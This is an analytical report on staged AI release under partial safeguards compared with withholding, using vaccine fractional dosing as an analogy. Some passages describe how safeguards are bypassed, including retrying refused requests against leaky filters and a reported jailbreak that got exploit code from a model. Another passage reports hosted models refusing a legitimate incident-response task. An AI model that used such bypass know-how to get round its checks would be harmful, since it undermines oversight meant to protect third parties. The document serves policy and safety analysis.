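# Releasing AI systems in stages with partial safeguards, compared with waiting for full protection

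## The choices between full release and withholding

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the company use it, on terms the developer sets. Deciding whether and how to release a capable model is hard because people can use the same capabilities for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in. Developers try to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering what users send and receive, and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse, but these safeguards catch only some of it. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Toby Shevlane described the choice of how to share such a model as a dilemma.

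*Withholding* means keeping the capability from everyone outside the company until the safeguards meet a stated standard. A developer can instead release the model behind *partial safeguards*, which it knows will stop some misuse but not all. *Staged release* means giving access in steps, to more people or to more of the capability, with time between steps to learn and adjust. Developers usually combine it with partial safeguards, since the reason to go slowly is that nobody fully trusts the safeguards yet.

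### Five release options

A developer can vary who gets access and how strictly the safeguards restrict each user. The *coverage* of a release is the share of potential beneficiaries it reaches, including people it could protect. The *strength of protection* is the share of misuse that a safeguard stops, with more serious harms given more weight. For example, a company can give a nearly unguarded model to ten organisations, or a heavily guarded one to a hundred million people.

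The table below places the main options on these two scales. Hosted access means the model stays on the developer's servers and people reach it through a website or an API (a connection by which other software sends it requests). Open weights means anyone can download the model itself.

| Option | Who has access | Safeguards on each user | What the developer can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody outside the developer | None, beyond security against theft | Everything |
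| Selected partners | A short list of organisations | Often light, with contracts and vetting in place of filters | Can add partners or end their access |
| Tiered access | Many people at a basic level, fewer at higher ones | Strict for strangers, lighter for people whose identity and purpose the developer has verified | Can move people between tiers |
| General hosted release | Anyone who opens an account | Much the same for everybody | Can tighten, loosen or withdraw |
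| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Only what training built in, which users can remove | Very little |

One model can belong to several rows at once. A developer might sell a filtered version to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, while letting a few partners use the same model without the filters.

The case for releasing a model to selected partners usually depends on who the partners are. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, compares a public release, which gives the newest model to both defender and attacker, with a pre-release to the defender alone, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied that idea to software security, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar program with tiers of access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025)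 explain the general reason for tiers in Google DeepMind's plans. If only vetted groups can reach a dangerous capability, and only for vetted uses, an attacker has fewer places to try an attack. They add that a developer could also reduce the access of a user who keeps setting off the safety monitors.

Withholding a model prevents people outside the company from examining it as well as using it. It may also work for less time than the developer intends, because a comparable capability may reach the public from another source while the developer is still working on its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them less than a year behind on prominent benchmarks.

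### The gradient of release and structured access

Much of this vocabulary goes back to two papers. In one, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman looked at systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and placed their releases on a scale with six levels: fully closed; gradual or staged; hosted; cloud-based or API; downloadable; and fully open, which adds the training data and other components to the download. She argued that "open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range, and that as a system opens, outsiders can audit and study it better but the developer has less control over it. She also warned that keeping systems closed concentrates power in the few companies rich enough to build them.

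Solaiman treated the choice of whom to admit as separate from the technical one. A developer can *gate* an API or a download, admitting only people it has selected, though she thought gated downloads unreliable because researchers pass files to one another. Her line does not include the strength of the safeguards. She discussed content filters, limits on the number of requests and similar controls separately, as things a developer adds at any level. That works for describing how companies release models, but it omits half of the comparison in this report, in which a developer may have to choose between strong safeguards with few users and weak safeguards with many.

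In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane gave a name to the options between full release and withholding. He proposed that developers arrange controlled, arm's-length interactions with their systems instead of handing them out, so that people could use the safe capabilities while the dangerous ones stayed out of general reach. The developer must restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying it. Structured access is therefore a poor fit for downloadable weights, which users can modify themselves.

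Both authors assumed that the developer decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would instead have regulating bodies administer tiers of access that sort users by purpose (learning, exploration, and frontier work).

### Hosted access and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Every request passes through those machines, so the developer can log and filter requests, limit how many each user sends, suspend accounts, replace the model with a corrected version, or shut down the service. For example, Solaiman records that Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after people had pointed to risks such as disinformation.

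Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, their requests no longer pass through the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists what the developer loses. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models. The developer cannot see who runs the model or for what, spot a pattern of abuse, or trace a particular harm to its source. Anyone with some skill can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) until the safeguards are gone, then share the altered copy with many others. Users with no bad intent may also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune on ordinary data. Fixes are harder to distribute too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a host can roll out a fix to every user, whereas the publisher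 of open weights can only offer one and hope that people install it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that there is "no undo button" once a model's weights are released. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a model down, which is a real obstacle to casual misusers even though copies survive elsewhere. The largest models also need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

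Control through hosting also has gaps. Users share passwords and screens, a determined attacker can do damage just by sending queries, and a host that sees each request still knows little about how the answer is used.

Open release also has benefits that hosted access does not. Researchers can look inside the model and check the developer's claims. Hospitals and ministries can run it without sending data abroad, speakers of smaller languages can adapt it, and defenders can keep running it on their own equipment during an attack. Tse and colleagues consider these benefits substantial, and nobody in this debate seriously treats them as negligible.

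For staging, the most important difference is that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. Open weights can therefore only be the last stage, and a developer who is unsure loses less by trying hosted access first. Staging also needs good security, because the weights can leak early. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

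### How "staged release" changed its meaning

"Staged release" at first meant releasing a sequence of different models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) used the phrase for OpenAI's publication of GPT-2, a language model that came out in four sizes over nine months of 2019, the smallest first. Larger versions wrote more reliable text, so each stage released a more capable model. Anyone could download each version once it was out, and no release could be reversed. The delays were meant to give the developer time to study each model before deciding about the next, and to give the public time to get used to the idea of such models.

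Two years later, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) used "staged release" with a different emphasis, treating a stage as a set of people with access. It recommended outside audits during a staged release and suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose the people and organisations given early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering audit.

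Staged release now usually means giving more people access to the same model over time. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives the example of a developer who starts with API access for registered users and widens access after monitoring has gone well. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can restrict access again.

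Publishing a small model first, the older form of staged release, gives a developer evidence about a weaker system, which may not carry over to the stronger one. In the newer form, the developer widens access to a hosted model and learns about that model directly, but from users it has picked, who may behave better than the public will. An argument for one form therefore doesn't necessarily support the other. In this report, "staged release" can refer to either form, but it means the newer one unless otherwise stated.

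### What counts as full safeguards

"Waiting until the model is safe" has no clear meaning without a test for safety. Here, *full safeguards* means safeguards that meet a standard set in advance for general release. They may still have a *bypass* (or jailbreak), which is a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should block.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, is a written example of such a standard. Companies that sign the voluntary Code write down tiers of risk, the criteria by which they will call a risk acceptable, and the safeguards they would need at each tier. They have to confirm this document at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and assess the model against it before launch. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the full assessment. They then decide whether to proceed based on the result.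 The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists this clause alongside the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published for themselves.

Each company largely writes its own test for release. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for releasing open weights, and observed that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous. Passing the test is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Shah and colleagues want developers to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level, and to have a red team (specialists who deliberately attack the safeguards) look for holes in it. They concede that although red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, nobody yet knows well how to turn that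 measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the measures a company may use to bring a risk down to the acceptable level under the Code. Staging can therefore be part of meeting the standard as well as an alternative to waiting for it. A safeguard too weak to meet the standard in a public release might meet it when only two hundred known users have access.

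### Users, defenders and third parties

"Protecting people" is just as vague until one says which people. *Users* want the model for ordinary, legitimate work, so they gain from access and lose when safeguards get in their way. *Defenders*, such as security teams and the maintainers of widely used software, have the job of preventing or repairing harm. *Third parties* may never use the model, but they bear the consequences of what others do with it. They include customers whose bank details are stolen and patients in a hospital whose computers have stopped working. A release can also help them if defenders use the model to repair the systems they depend on.

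In practice, the interests of these groups can conflict, because a safeguard that ordinary users would never notice can block a defender during an emergency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face responded after an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of its production infrastructure, an intrusion it disclosed in July 2026. Its response team wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried frontier models behind commercial APIs, but these refused because the requests contained real attack commands, which triggered safeguards against offensive use. The team then finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model it ran on its own machines.

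The episode does not prove that open weights make the world safer, and the paper adds that releasing weights publicly would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve.

Releasing a model in stages with partial safeguards may protect more people than waiting, depending on how much misuse the safeguards stop and how much legitimate work they block. The choice also depends on when weak protection for many people is better than strong protection for a few, and on whether withholding the model delays people who would misuse it or mostly those who would use it well. Giving defenders early access helps more if they can fix enough before everyone else catches up. How long a safeguard remains effective depends on how fast misusers learn to bypass it and how fast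 the developer can fix it. If the first stage passes without serious misuse, the model may be safe, or the people likely to misuse it may not have tried it yet. The developer also needs to know whether it can still withdraw access if a stage goes badly.

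## Coverage against strength of protection in vaccine dosing

When there isn't enough vaccine during an epidemic, health officials can give full doses to a few people and nothing to everyone else, or split each dose to give several times as many people weaker protection. Epidemiologists call the second option *fractional dosing*. They have worked out when it protects more people, and governments have used it in an outbreak, so vaccines are a good case for studying the trade-off before applying it to AI.

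### The rule for splitting doses

Suppose for now that a vaccine with 95% *efficacy* fully protects 95 of every 100 people who receive it. Let E(x) be the efficacy of a fraction x of a dose, so that E(1) is the efficacy of a full dose and E(1/5) that of a fifth. A stock of S full doses is enough to give S/x people a dose of size x, which protects

(S/x) × E(x)

people. Full doses protect S × E(1) people. Dividing both by S shows that splitting protects more people when

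E(x)/x > E(1).

For example, one million full doses at 95% efficacy protect 950,000 people. The same stock split into fifths reaches five million people. At 60% efficacy, the fifths would protect three million of them, and at 30%, 1.5 million. Fifths protect fewer people than full doses only if their efficacy is below 19%, since 19% of five million is 950,000.

Four million of the five million people would otherwise have received no vaccine. The other million are worse off with the change, because their vaccine's efficacy falls from 95% to 30%. The rule compares only totals, so it doesn't reflect their loss. A doctor thinking about one patient would refuse the change because of that drop in efficacy.

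The rule also assumes there are enough unprotected people to use the extra doses. If one million doses must cover two million people, splitting each dose into more than two parts has no benefit. Wu, Peak and colleagues (2016), in *Fractional Dosing of Yellow Fever Vaccine to Extend Supply*, found that the benefit of splitting doses also shrinks to almost nothing when full doses are nearly enough to stop the epidemic by themselves.

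The benefit of splitting vaccine doses among more people depends on how much protection the last part of each dose adds. If efficacy rose in proportion to the dose, splitting would make no difference to total protection. *Predicting Efficacies of Fractional Doses of Vaccines by Using Neutralizing Antibody Levels* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 studies and predicted that the protection from mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 falls only slowly between a full dose and a half dose. Splitting suits vaccines like these, but it would fail for a vaccine that does almost nothing below a certain dose.

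### The yellow fever campaign of 2016

Yellow fever is a mosquito-borne disease with no specific treatment. An outbreak began in Angola in December 2015 and spread to the Democratic Republic of Congo. The world's emergency stockpile held about six million doses of vaccine, and the response in the two countries used about 30 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) expected to have about 2.5 million full doses for Kinshasa, a city of more than 12 million people, and proposed splitting most of them into fifths.

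Wu and colleagues modelled the plan before the campaign. They estimated that vaccines had already reached 20% of the city, and that full doses alone would raise the immune share to 37%. Giving one-fifth doses to everyone aged two or over would raise it to 99% if a fifth worked as well as a full dose, 68% if its efficacy was 60%, and 44% if its efficacy was 30%. If each case would infect four others in a city with no immunity, they calculated that fifths would prevent 7.1 million, 5.4 million and 1.25 million more infections than full doses at those three levels of efficacy. For these figures, they assumed that the epidemic would keep spreading until it ran out of people to infect. Because they took a full dose to be 100% effective, fifths would break even with full doses at an efficacy of 20%.

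In August 2016, the yellow fever vaccination campaign gave a fifth of a dose to nearly 7.5 million people and full doses to nearly half a million young children and pregnant women (Wu and Peak, 2024, *Modeling Fractional-Dose Emergency Vaccination Campaigns for Yellow Fever*). Together they made up an estimated 98% of the people the campaign was meant to reach.

Casey, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Immunogenicity of Fractional-Dose Vaccine during a Yellow Fever Outbreak*, took blood from people at six of the vaccination sites. A month after the injection, 98% of 716 participants had antibodies against the virus, and after a year 97% of 684 did. Of the 493 who had no antibodies beforehand, 98% developed them. The study had no comparison group that received full doses. The outbreak was fading by the time of the campaign, so the researchers could not measure how much transmission the campaign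 prevented.

A later trial helps explain why one-fifth doses worked so well. In *Low-Dose Yellow Fever Vaccine in Adults in Africa*, Kimathi, Juan-Giner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 480 adults in Uganda and Kenya to a standard dose of 13,803 international units or to one of three much smaller doses. After 28 days, 500 units had produced antibodies in about as many people as the standard dose, with less than a twenty-fifth as much vaccine. The researchers could not show the same for 250 units. The smaller doses also worked more slowly. At ten days, 61% of people given 500 units had responded, compared with 85% of those given the standard dose.

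The full dose therefore contained far more vaccine than most adults needed. Many people in Kinshasa got close to full protection, so the campaign never tested whether weak protection for many is better than strong protection for few. Wu and colleagues said the plan would still be worthwhile if the one-fifth doses turned out weaker than expected, but that they were not recommending that officials stretch a vaccine until they knowingly weakened it.

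### Simulations and a trial for COVID-19

COVID-19 vaccines were a harder case, because smaller doses might have protected people less. In *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines*, Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) simulated an epidemic with a single peak. They assumed that full doses would reach 0.25% of the population a day, oldest first, and that halving the dose would double that rate. They varied how much efficacy the smaller dose lost and how fast the virus spread.

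The table gives some of their results, with the efficacy that the simple rule would require for comparison.

| Full-dose efficacy | Smaller dose | Its efficacy | Efficacy the simple rule requires | Deaths compared with full doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Half | 95% | 47.5% | 22–47% fewer |
| 95% | Half | 76% | 47.5% | 13–22% fewer |
| 70% | Half | 49% | 35% | From 1% more to 15% fewer |
| 70% | Half | 34% | 35% | 5–26% more |
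| 70% | Quarter | 34% | 17.5% | From 3% more to 21% fewer |

Smaller doses saved lives in most of the simulations, but the simple rule set the required efficacy too low. In the last row, quarter doses had nearly twice that efficacy, and deaths still rose slightly in some scenarios. This is probably because the rule assumes that people without a dose never get one. In the simulation they were only waiting, and most were young, while the weaker protection went first to the old, who were most likely to die. However, real COVID-19 vaccines protected better against death than against infection, which favours splitting doses.

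Więcek and colleagues also considered the risks that immunity from smaller doses might fade sooner and that partial immunity might encourage viral evolution. They thought the policy worth testing partly because officials could reverse it by giving a larger second dose or a booster. Britain took a similar approach in December 2020, when it delayed second doses to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first dose. It later shortened the gap for some adults when the Delta variant spread. Wu and Peak point out that much the same calculation applies, since delaying second doses can increase total protection if one dose gives more than half the protection of two.

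The best direct test of smaller first-course doses is a randomized trial in Nigeria, but its evidence is weak. *Safety and immunogenicity of fractional COVID-19 vaccine doses in Nigerian adults* (Salako, Musa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,894 adults enrolled at five sites, who received full, half or quarter doses of the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson vaccine, or full or half doses of Pfizer's. It was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the smaller doses were not worse than full ones by more than a set margin, here 20 percentage points. The researchers counted a person as responding if their antibodies rose at least 2.5-fold in 28 days.

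About 33% responded in both the full-dose and smaller-dose groups. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson fractional doses met the margin. Pfizer's half dose just missed it. The response rate was 39% with the half dose and 43% with the full dose, and the statistical uncertainty allowed for a shortfall of up to 20.5 points.

The doses may have looked alike for reasons unrelated to how well they work. About 68% of participants already had antibodies before the injection, and the researchers suspected that many had levels too high for any dose to raise much. Among people without antibodies, they reported that none of the smaller doses met the 20-point margin, although Johnson & Johnson's half dose does meet it in the paper's table. These groups had fewer than 30 people each. The study had also lost 59% of its participants by day 28, and the final analysis covered only 540. A 20-point margin is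 also wide when only a third of people respond to the full dose.

Non-inferiority is also a stricter test than the rule for splitting doses. A half dose that protected two-thirds as large a share of recipients as a full dose could fail a non-inferiority trial and still be the better use of a scarce stock, because the same stock would reach twice as many people.

Fractional dosing also faces a political objection. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling comparative cost-effectiveness of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose fractionation in India*, found that one-eighth doses gave the best value of the options they simulated, but warned that rich countries might feel less pressure to share full doses if poor countries made do with fractions. A similar worry applies to AI, since a developer that can already sell a model with partial safeguards has less reason to finish better ones.

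### Protecting some people completely or everyone somewhat

An efficacy of 60% can mean two different things. An *all-or-nothing* vaccine makes 60% of recipients immune and does nothing for the rest. A *leaky* vaccine makes everyone 60% less likely to catch the disease each time they are exposed. Both prevent the same share of infections after one exposure, but after repeated exposures more people will have been infected with the leaky vaccine than with the all-or-nothing one.

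Take a disease where every infectious mosquito bite would infect an unprotected person. With an all-or-nothing vaccine, 60% of recipients stay healthy however often they are bitten. With a leaky one, 60% escape the first bite, 36% escape two, and fewer than 1% escape ten. If E is the chance of escaping each bite, the chance of escaping k bites is E multiplied by itself k times, so splitting a leaky vaccine protects more people only when

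E(x)^k / x > E(1)^k.

The next table again covers a stock of one million doses, this time for a leaky vaccine with an efficacy of 95% for a full dose and 60% for a fifth of a dose.

| Infectious bites per person | Still healthy with 1 million full doses | Still healthy with 5 million fifths | Efficacy a fifth would need to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 3,000,000 | 19% |
| 3 | 857,000 | 1,080,000 | 56% |
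| 5 | 774,000 | 389,000 | 69% |
| 10 | 599,000 | 30,000 | 81% |

If each person is bitten once, one-fifth doses protect three times as many people as full doses, but if each person is bitten ten times, they protect only a twentieth as many. Repeated exposure reduces the weaker dose's protection more because each bite is another chance for it to fail, and the small differences in protection multiply.

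Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their epidemic model. If the yellow fever vaccine were leaky, a fifth of a dose would need an efficacy of 80–90% to be worth using where transmission was high. They thought the vaccine was much more likely to be all-or-nothing. In a Brazilian trial of very small doses, fewer people responded, but those who did had antibody levels similar to those of people given larger doses.

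### Applying the comparison to AI

The comparison with AI is this report's own. Releasing a model to a few users with strong safeguards resembles giving a few people full doses, and releasing it to many users with a partial safeguard resembles giving many people fractional doses. Vaccine dosing and AI release differ in three important ways.

A weak vaccine dose does not add a new source of infection. If the one-fifth doses given in Kinshasa had been useless, officials would have wasted the stock but not added to the outbreak. Releasing a weakly safeguarded model does add a hazard, because some of the new users will misuse it. Suppose that, for every thousand users, legitimate work with the model prevents 10 serious incidents, while misuse without a safeguard would cause 40 that the misusers could not have caused with another tool. If a safeguard stops 80% of this misuse, the release still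 causes 8 incidents, for a net reduction of two, but if it stops only 70%, the release causes 12, for a net increase of two.

Under these invented figures, a release to a million similar users would multiply any gain or loss by a thousand. Vaccinating more people with a weak dose still helps a little, as long as nobody gives up a better dose for it. With AI, wider coverage helps only if the strength of protection exceeds a minimum, which is 75% in this example.

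A vaccine protects the person who takes it, so patients have a reason to want a strong dose. A safeguard on an AI user protects other people, and the user gains little from it. The number of users behind a safeguard is also a poor measure of how many people are safe, because one misuser can harm thousands of third parties. Vaccinated people do protect others by not passing the virus on, and if enough people are immune, it cannot spread to the rest. Filtering 95% of accounts gives no such protection if misusers can move to the other 5%.

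Finally, safeguards such as filters do not have to be divided among users as vaccine doses do. The number of users affects the cost of running a filter but not how well it works. The scarce resources are the time to develop better safeguards and the staff who vet applicants, monitor use and investigate suspicious accounts.

The dosing rule can still help with some of these. A team might have time either to investigate 1,000 suspicious accounts thoroughly, catching 95% of the misusers among them, or to check 5,000 similar accounts quickly. The quick checks would catch more misusers in total if they found more than 19% of those among the 5,000. The rule applies here because all 5,000 people already have access, so a check can only reduce the hazard. It would not apply if the team were deciding how many new applicants to admit, because each misuser who passed a quick check would add to the hazard.

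The distinction between leaky and all-or-nothing protection also applies to AI. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests can be leaky, because a user whose request it refuses can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A developer who tests a safeguard only on single requests will therefore overestimate how well it stops persistent misusers, unless it also limits how often they can try, for instance by suspending their accounts.

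The vaccine case shows only that strong protection for a few people is not automatically better than weak protection for many. A developer comparing a narrow release with a wide one has to count what happens to the people the narrow release leaves out, as well as the harm the wide release adds. The 19% threshold does not apply to the decision to release a model, and the success in Kinshasa is not evidence that weak AI safeguards are good enough.

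## What a partial safeguard stops and what it costs

A developer choosing between release and delay has to estimate how much misuse its safeguards would stop and how much legitimate work they would block.

### Four layers of safeguards

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write code for breaking into a hospital's network. The first safeguard is the model, which its developer has trained to refuse such requests.

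The second layer consists of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check conversations for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

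When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. A legitimate user therefore loses only the difference in quality between the two models. At launch, this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure doesn't measure *friction*, the share of legitimate value that safeguards destroy, because it counts every session equally, and the people affected include security engineers and biologists, who may have had the most to gain from the stronger model.

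If the hospital request gets past the classifiers, the developer may still catch the user by monitoring the account, because fifty questions about the same hospital's network look suspicious even if each could look innocent alone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists enforcement against individual users separately from monitoring of conversations. OpenAI trained the later GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as a possible high risk, so evidence from the account can make the first layer stricter.

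Finally, the developer can review conversations afterwards, which is too late to take back an answer but can reveal a bypass that the developer then fixes. For this reason, Anthropic required customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes a planned alternative in which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves.

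Several imperfect layers can add up to strong protection. If trained refusals stopped 80% of harmful requests and classifiers caught 90%, only 2% would get through both, provided the classifiers did just as well on the requests the model failed to refuse. But a request that defeats one layer may be more likely to defeat the next. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) got better protection by combining a classifier with a *probe*, a detector that uses little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activity. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, so each caught more of what the other missed.

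### The safety margin

A classifier will misjudge some requests that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. Anthropic allows for this with a *safety margin*, blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Looking for flaws in software is ambiguous, since defenders and attackers both do it, while building a chain of exploits is harmful. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the harmful and ambiguous requests along with some of the benign ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available, though it expected the larger margin to frustrate users.

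The margin also limits what someone can gain from a bypass, because getting slightly past the classifiers only gets them answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor bypass. A narrow harmful bypass lets someone get one dangerous behaviour from the model, and a universal bypass lets them get a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic considered the best-known bypass of Fable 5 minor, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report led to the model being suspended in June 2026. Anthropic's investigation found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique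 in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed account of harmless uses. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards before releasing the model would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

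A developer can interrupt users less often by making a classifier more accurate or by allowing more kinds of request. Anthropic says the biology update mainly improved accuracy. Its cybersecurity update for Fable 5.1 did some of both. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the update let them look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. A fall in blocked requests therefore does not by itself show that a safeguard has become more accurate.

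### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. At these invented rates, it blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, and lets 50 harmful requests through.

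| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, it would wrongly block about 500 requests, and roughly two-thirds of all blocked requests would be harmful. Catching the last 5% of harmful requests instead would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

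A developer that banned every user after one blocked request would therefore ban mostly innocent people. Repeated blocks are better evidence of misuse. At a 1% error rate, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block but only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. This assumes the errors are independent, which they often won't be. Someone who tests hospital networks for a living will trigger the same classifier every day, and automatic bans for repeated blocks would affect such people most. Developers can avoid some of these bans by checking who the user is.

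Developers can also use a check that takes little compute to decide which requests need a more careful one. Cunningham and colleagues tested such a system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The first check, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million requests, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refusals were correct. But 500 is fewer than the 950 correct blocks in the table, so if their system catches most harmful requests on the weapons topics it covers, those requests must be rarer than one in a thousand.

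### Counting harm instead of misusers

Some misusers do far more damage than others, so the share of misusers a safeguard stops can be a misleading measure of protection. *Opportunistic misusers* act only when misuse takes little money or effort. *Sophisticated misusers* have the skill or money to defeat safeguards or obtain a similar capability elsewhere. The numbers in the following illustration are again invented.

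| | People | Harm each | Total harm | Share stopped | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |
| Sophisticated | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Total | 1,010 | | 3,000 | 94% | 1,150 |

The safeguard stops 94% of misusers but prevents only 38% of the harm. Stopping every opportunistic misuser would raise the share of harm prevented to 40%, while stopping half of the sophisticated ones would raise it to 65%. The developer would therefore do better to focus on the ten sophisticated misusers than on the remaining fifty opportunistic ones.

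That conclusion depends on what the ten would do without the model. If they could cause the same harm with another tool, blocking them would prevent nothing, so the developer should leave their 2,000 units out of the calculation. The safeguard would then stop 95% of the harm that the release adds.

In the system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards are an attempt to make malicious use "at scale" harder. Such safeguards may work well against people who need thousands of answers, but less well against a skilled attacker who needs only a few.

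### Comparing release with waiting

A simple formula can compare a month of hosted release with a month of waiting. Let b be the monthly benefit of the model if safeguards cost users nothing, and m the monthly harm from misuse if there were no safeguards. Both exclude whatever people could already do with substitutes. With d for the strength of protection and f for the friction,

monthly gain = b(1 − f) − m(1 − d).

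If b is 10, f is 0.1, m is 12 and d is 0.9, legitimate users gain 9 a month and misuse does 1.2 of harm, so releasing is better than waiting by 7.8 a month. The units are invented, but they might stand for serious incidents prevented or caused.

The formula also gives the minimum strength of protection that a release needs. The gain is positive whenever

d > 1 − b(1 − f)/m,

which is 25% here. If misuse without safeguards were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be 92.5%, and the 90% safeguard would leave the release worse than waiting by 3 units a month.

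The formula can also help a developer choose a safety margin. A wider margin usually increases both protection and friction, so it is easiest to justify where misuse would do the most damage. Suppose widening the margin raises d from 0.9 to 0.95 and f from 0.1 to 0.2. Legitimate users lose 1 unit of benefit, but only 0.6 units of harm are prevented, so the gain falls from 7.8 to 7.4. If m were 60 instead of 12, the same change would prevent 3 units of harm and be worth making.

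The formula applies only if the developer can withdraw access when the gain turns negative, so it is unsuitable for open weights. It also treats d as fixed, although d changes as misusers learn and developers repair safeguards. Finally, it subtracts harm to third parties from benefits to users as if the same people received both, so a third party such as a hospital patient might reasonably object even when the total is positive.

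### Rare catastrophes in biology and cybersecurity

A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a monthly benefit. Suppose that, even with the safeguards, the release in the first example also carries a 0.1% monthly chance of a loss of 10,000. This adds an expected loss of 10 a month, turning the gain of 7.8 into a net loss of 2.2. The release would break even at a monthly chance of 0.078%, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

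Even stopping all everyday misuse would save 1.2 units a month and still leave this release with a loss of 1. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save 5 units a month and turn the loss into a gain of 2.8.

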